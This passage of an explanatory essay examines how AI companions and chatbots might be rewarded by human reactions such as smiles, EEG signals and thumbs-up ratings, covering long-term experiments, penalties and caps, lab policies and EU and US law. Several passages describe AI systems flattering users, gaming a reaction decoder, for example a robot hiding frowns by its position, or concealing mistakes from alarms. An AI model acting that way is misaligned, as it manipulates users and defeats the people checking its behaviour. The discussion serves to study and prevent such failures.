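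A companion robot could use surveys in much the same way. At random moments, it would ask its owner whether they were glad it had just said that, and a model would learn to predict the answer from the conversation and the owner's face. The predicted answer would be the reward instead of the smile. If people smile when frustrated but then answer no, the model would learn to discount those smiles.

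The robot could still learn to produce whatever expression raises the prediction, so its developers would have to keep asking new questions and retraining the model on the answers. One question a day gives only 365 answers a year from each owner, so the model would have to learn from many households.

Surveys would work for healthy volunteers in EEG caps too. They are hardest to use with people who can't easily speak or move, the group that Zhang and colleagues' image interface is meant for. Even an occasional slow, deliberate yes or no from such a patient would be a useful check on the decoder, because it doesn't depend on its being right.

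### Judging by long-term behavior

Short tests miss what people learn from using a product for months. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google measured this learning for ads on its search pages. People who often see poor ads become less likely to click on any ad, an effect the researchers call ads blindness.

To measure the change, Google can show one group of users extra ads for several months and then show everyone the same pages. Any remaining difference in clicks comes from what the first group learned. Suppose the extra ads raise clicks by 4 percent at first, but once everyone sees the same pages, the group that had extra ads clicks 5 percent less than the other group. The long-term effect is 1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988, a loss of about 1 percent, while a short test would have shown a gain of 4 percent.

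*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had seen before drove this learning. Google used the results to give quality more weight in its ad auction and to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

Facebook found a similar pattern when it sent some users far fewer notifications. Usage fell at first, so a short test would have made the change look like a failure. Meta's analysts kept the experiment running for a year (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023). Usage slowly recovered, and by the end people who got fewer notifications were more satisfied and were using Facebook more than before.

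Instagram cut notifications by changing what its model predicted. The old model estimated how likely a person was to click on a notification, which favored people who would have opened the app anyway. The new model estimated how much difference the notification would make. Meta (2022) reported substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

Retention is still a weak safeguard. It tends to fall when a product annoys people, as clickbait and needless notifications do, but flattery and habit can raise it. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, did better on daily return visits, and habit brings people back whether or not they want to return.

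Ranking by engagement itself raises retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that when platforms kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, those users used the product much less. On Twitter, they saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. By that measure the ranked feed succeeded, even though it chose political tweets people wanted less. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users keep opening the app until their expected gain falls to zero, so a company that tracked only whether people left would notice the harm too late.

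An AI companion rewarded for smiles has the same problem. If its developers judged it by whether owners still used it after six months, both the reward and the test would favor flattery. Google's method would be more useful. Developers could give one group a smile-trained companion and another an ordinary one, switch both groups to the same companion after several months, and then compare how readily they accepted bad advice or how often they saw friends. This would show whether the smile training had changed people, but it would take months and probably thousands of participants.

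### Limiting the reaction's influence

The KL penalty kept Jaques and colleagues' chatbots from writing gibberish, but they still gushed. A companion built on a good language model could use the same penalty and would probably gush too. A robot trained from scratch could not use the penalty this way, because it has no sensible starting behavior to stay close to.

The penalty also depends only on how much the AI's behavior changes, regardless of how the change affects the decoder's reading. If a household robot learns to stand where the light makes frowns hard to see, its movements may hardly change, so the penalty would be small even though the robot is fooling the decoder.

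Better evidence, from Meta's chatbot and Kim and colleagues' simulated arm, supports giving the reaction a small weight in the total reward. But engineers can find a suitable weight only if they have a separate measure of success, as both teams did.

A cap works differently, because beyond a certain level a stronger reaction adds nothing to the score. In the earlier business-plan example, the flattering answer beat the frank one by 1.94 to 1.90 when the thumbs-up had a weight of 2. If the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is capped at 0.55, the frank answer's chance, the frank answer still scores 1.90 and the flattering one drops to 1.80. Any cap between 0.55 and 0.6 would also favor the frank answer, but above 0.6 the flattering one wins again.

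A cap suits smiles and arousal well, since most people want a companion to be pleasant but not to make them as happy as possible at every moment. This conclusion rests on the arithmetic of a cap, though, not on a trial. Some platforms already cap or normalize signals from blocking and reporting tools, but only to stop organized groups from abusing those tools. A cap also doesn't correct a decoder that mistakes grimaces for smiles, because a false reading just below the cap still earns its full reward.

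### Using reactions only to find failures

The most cautious approach is to keep reactions out of the reward and use them only to decide what to examine. Anthropic has done something close to this with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its chatbot, Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that the company first used an automated classifier to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations seeking personal advice. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9 percent where they didn't.

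The company then wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which the user pushed back the way real people do. During training, Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The reward did not include users' approval.

For the test, Anthropic used conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons, choosing ones in which an earlier model had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue them as if the earlier answers were its own, which makes it harder to change course. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of advice.

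Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. The graders were also versions of Claude, which may miss the same problems, although staff checked a small sample by hand. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people made better decisions.

A robot could treat a frown or an error-related potential as a reason to stop and ask, but the number of false alarms is an obstacle. The earlier classifier reports an error after 80 percent of wrong moves and 20 percent of right ones. If 2 percent of a robot's moves were wrong, then in 1,000 moves the classifier would flag 16 of the 20 mistakes and 196 correct moves, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be real. A robot that stopped for each one would be maddening. But an engineer who reviewed only the flagged moves would find mistakes nearly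 four times as often as in a random sample, so the signal is still useful for inspection.

The alarms must also not be used to train the robot, because it would then benefit from hiding its mistakes and the alarms would become less useful for finding them.

Alarms based on displeasure can't detect flattery, because flattered people don't frown. A companion's developers would also need to review a random sample of pleasant conversations, with the owners' consent. This costs more than watching for frowns, but it is the only part of this approach aimed at flattery, which is the failure chatbots have had.

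### What laboratories say they optimize

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI rejected "time spent or clicks" as measures of success and said that less time in the product often means ChatGPT has worked. But it also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Two months later, an internal memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users. The goal doesn't contradict the statement, which leaves room for targets based on how often people return.

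OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the model to pursue revenue for the company as a goal of its own. For example, it shouldn't push a paid plan on someone who is short of money and doesn't need one. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same rule as a commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" matters because OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

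OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 to warn that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail where people most need it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under the new version, the model should consider how a user might feel after more thought, such as whether they might regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to the user. It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

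Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance on itself unless this is in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

These documents describe the behavior the companies want but not the rewards they use to produce it. OpenAI says it doesn't intend the Spec as a full account of its training. A company could tell its model not to seek approval and still train it on thumbs-up ratings, so outsiders can't tell from the rules how much weight user signals get in training.

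The measured results are narrower than the policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update reduced answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI's new tests cover emotional reliance as well as mental health. Anthropic separately classified real conversations for signs of attachment to Claude and dependence on it. Both companies measured conversations, and neither result shows that fewer people became dependent. The documents also don't set rules for rewards based on faces or brain signals.

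### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the purpose or effect of distorting people's behavior, when this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system may fall under the ban even if it learned to manipulate without anyone intending it, for instance by gaming human feedback. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

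The Act's requirement of significant harm excludes a lot. The Act might prohibit an AI companion that encouraged a vulnerable user to stop taking medication, but probably not one that became a little more flattering each month. Its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of subliminal manipulation, but the Act doesn't ban such interfaces.

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A European preschool could not ordinarily use a robot tutor that estimates children's moods from their faces, as Gordon and colleagues' robot did. A call center could infer emotions from its customers' voices but not from its employees'.

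The limits of the ban are less clear for simpler signals. According to the preamble, detecting an obvious smile or frown isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A company might argue that its tutor counts smiles and infers nothing, though a regulator could reply that treating a smile as approval is an inference. An error-related potential in a factory worker's EEG shows that the worker noticed a mistake, which isn't obviously an emotion, so a robot that learned from this signal might fall outside the ban.

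Outside work and education, emotion recognition is mostly legal in the EU. Since August 2026, anyone who uses such a system has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. The AI Act also classes these systems as high-risk, which adds separate duties on testing and oversight. Under European data protection law, a company also needs a legal basis for collecting the recordings.

In the United States, at least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws, with different definitions and rights.

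| State | In effect since | Main rule | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Companies need consent | Covers only data used or intended for identifying people |
| California | January 2025 | People can limit some uses | Excludes information inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Companies need consent | Added to a law on genetic privacy |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Companies need consent | Covers only the central nervous system |

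These laws regulate how companies collect and use the data, and none of them bans using brain signals as a reward. A headset maker could train a game on its customers' EEG if the customers agreed. In Colorado, it might not need consent under the neural data rule, as long as it didn't use the recordings to identify anyone. The Colorado and Connecticut laws also don't protect people as employees, but California's does.

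A camera that films a smile doesn't measure nervous activity, so the rules on neural data don't cover it, although laws on biometric data may. The neural data rules also don't cover a video maker who edits clips to raise the brain responses that a model such as TRIBE v2 predicts, since nobody measures the viewers' brains.
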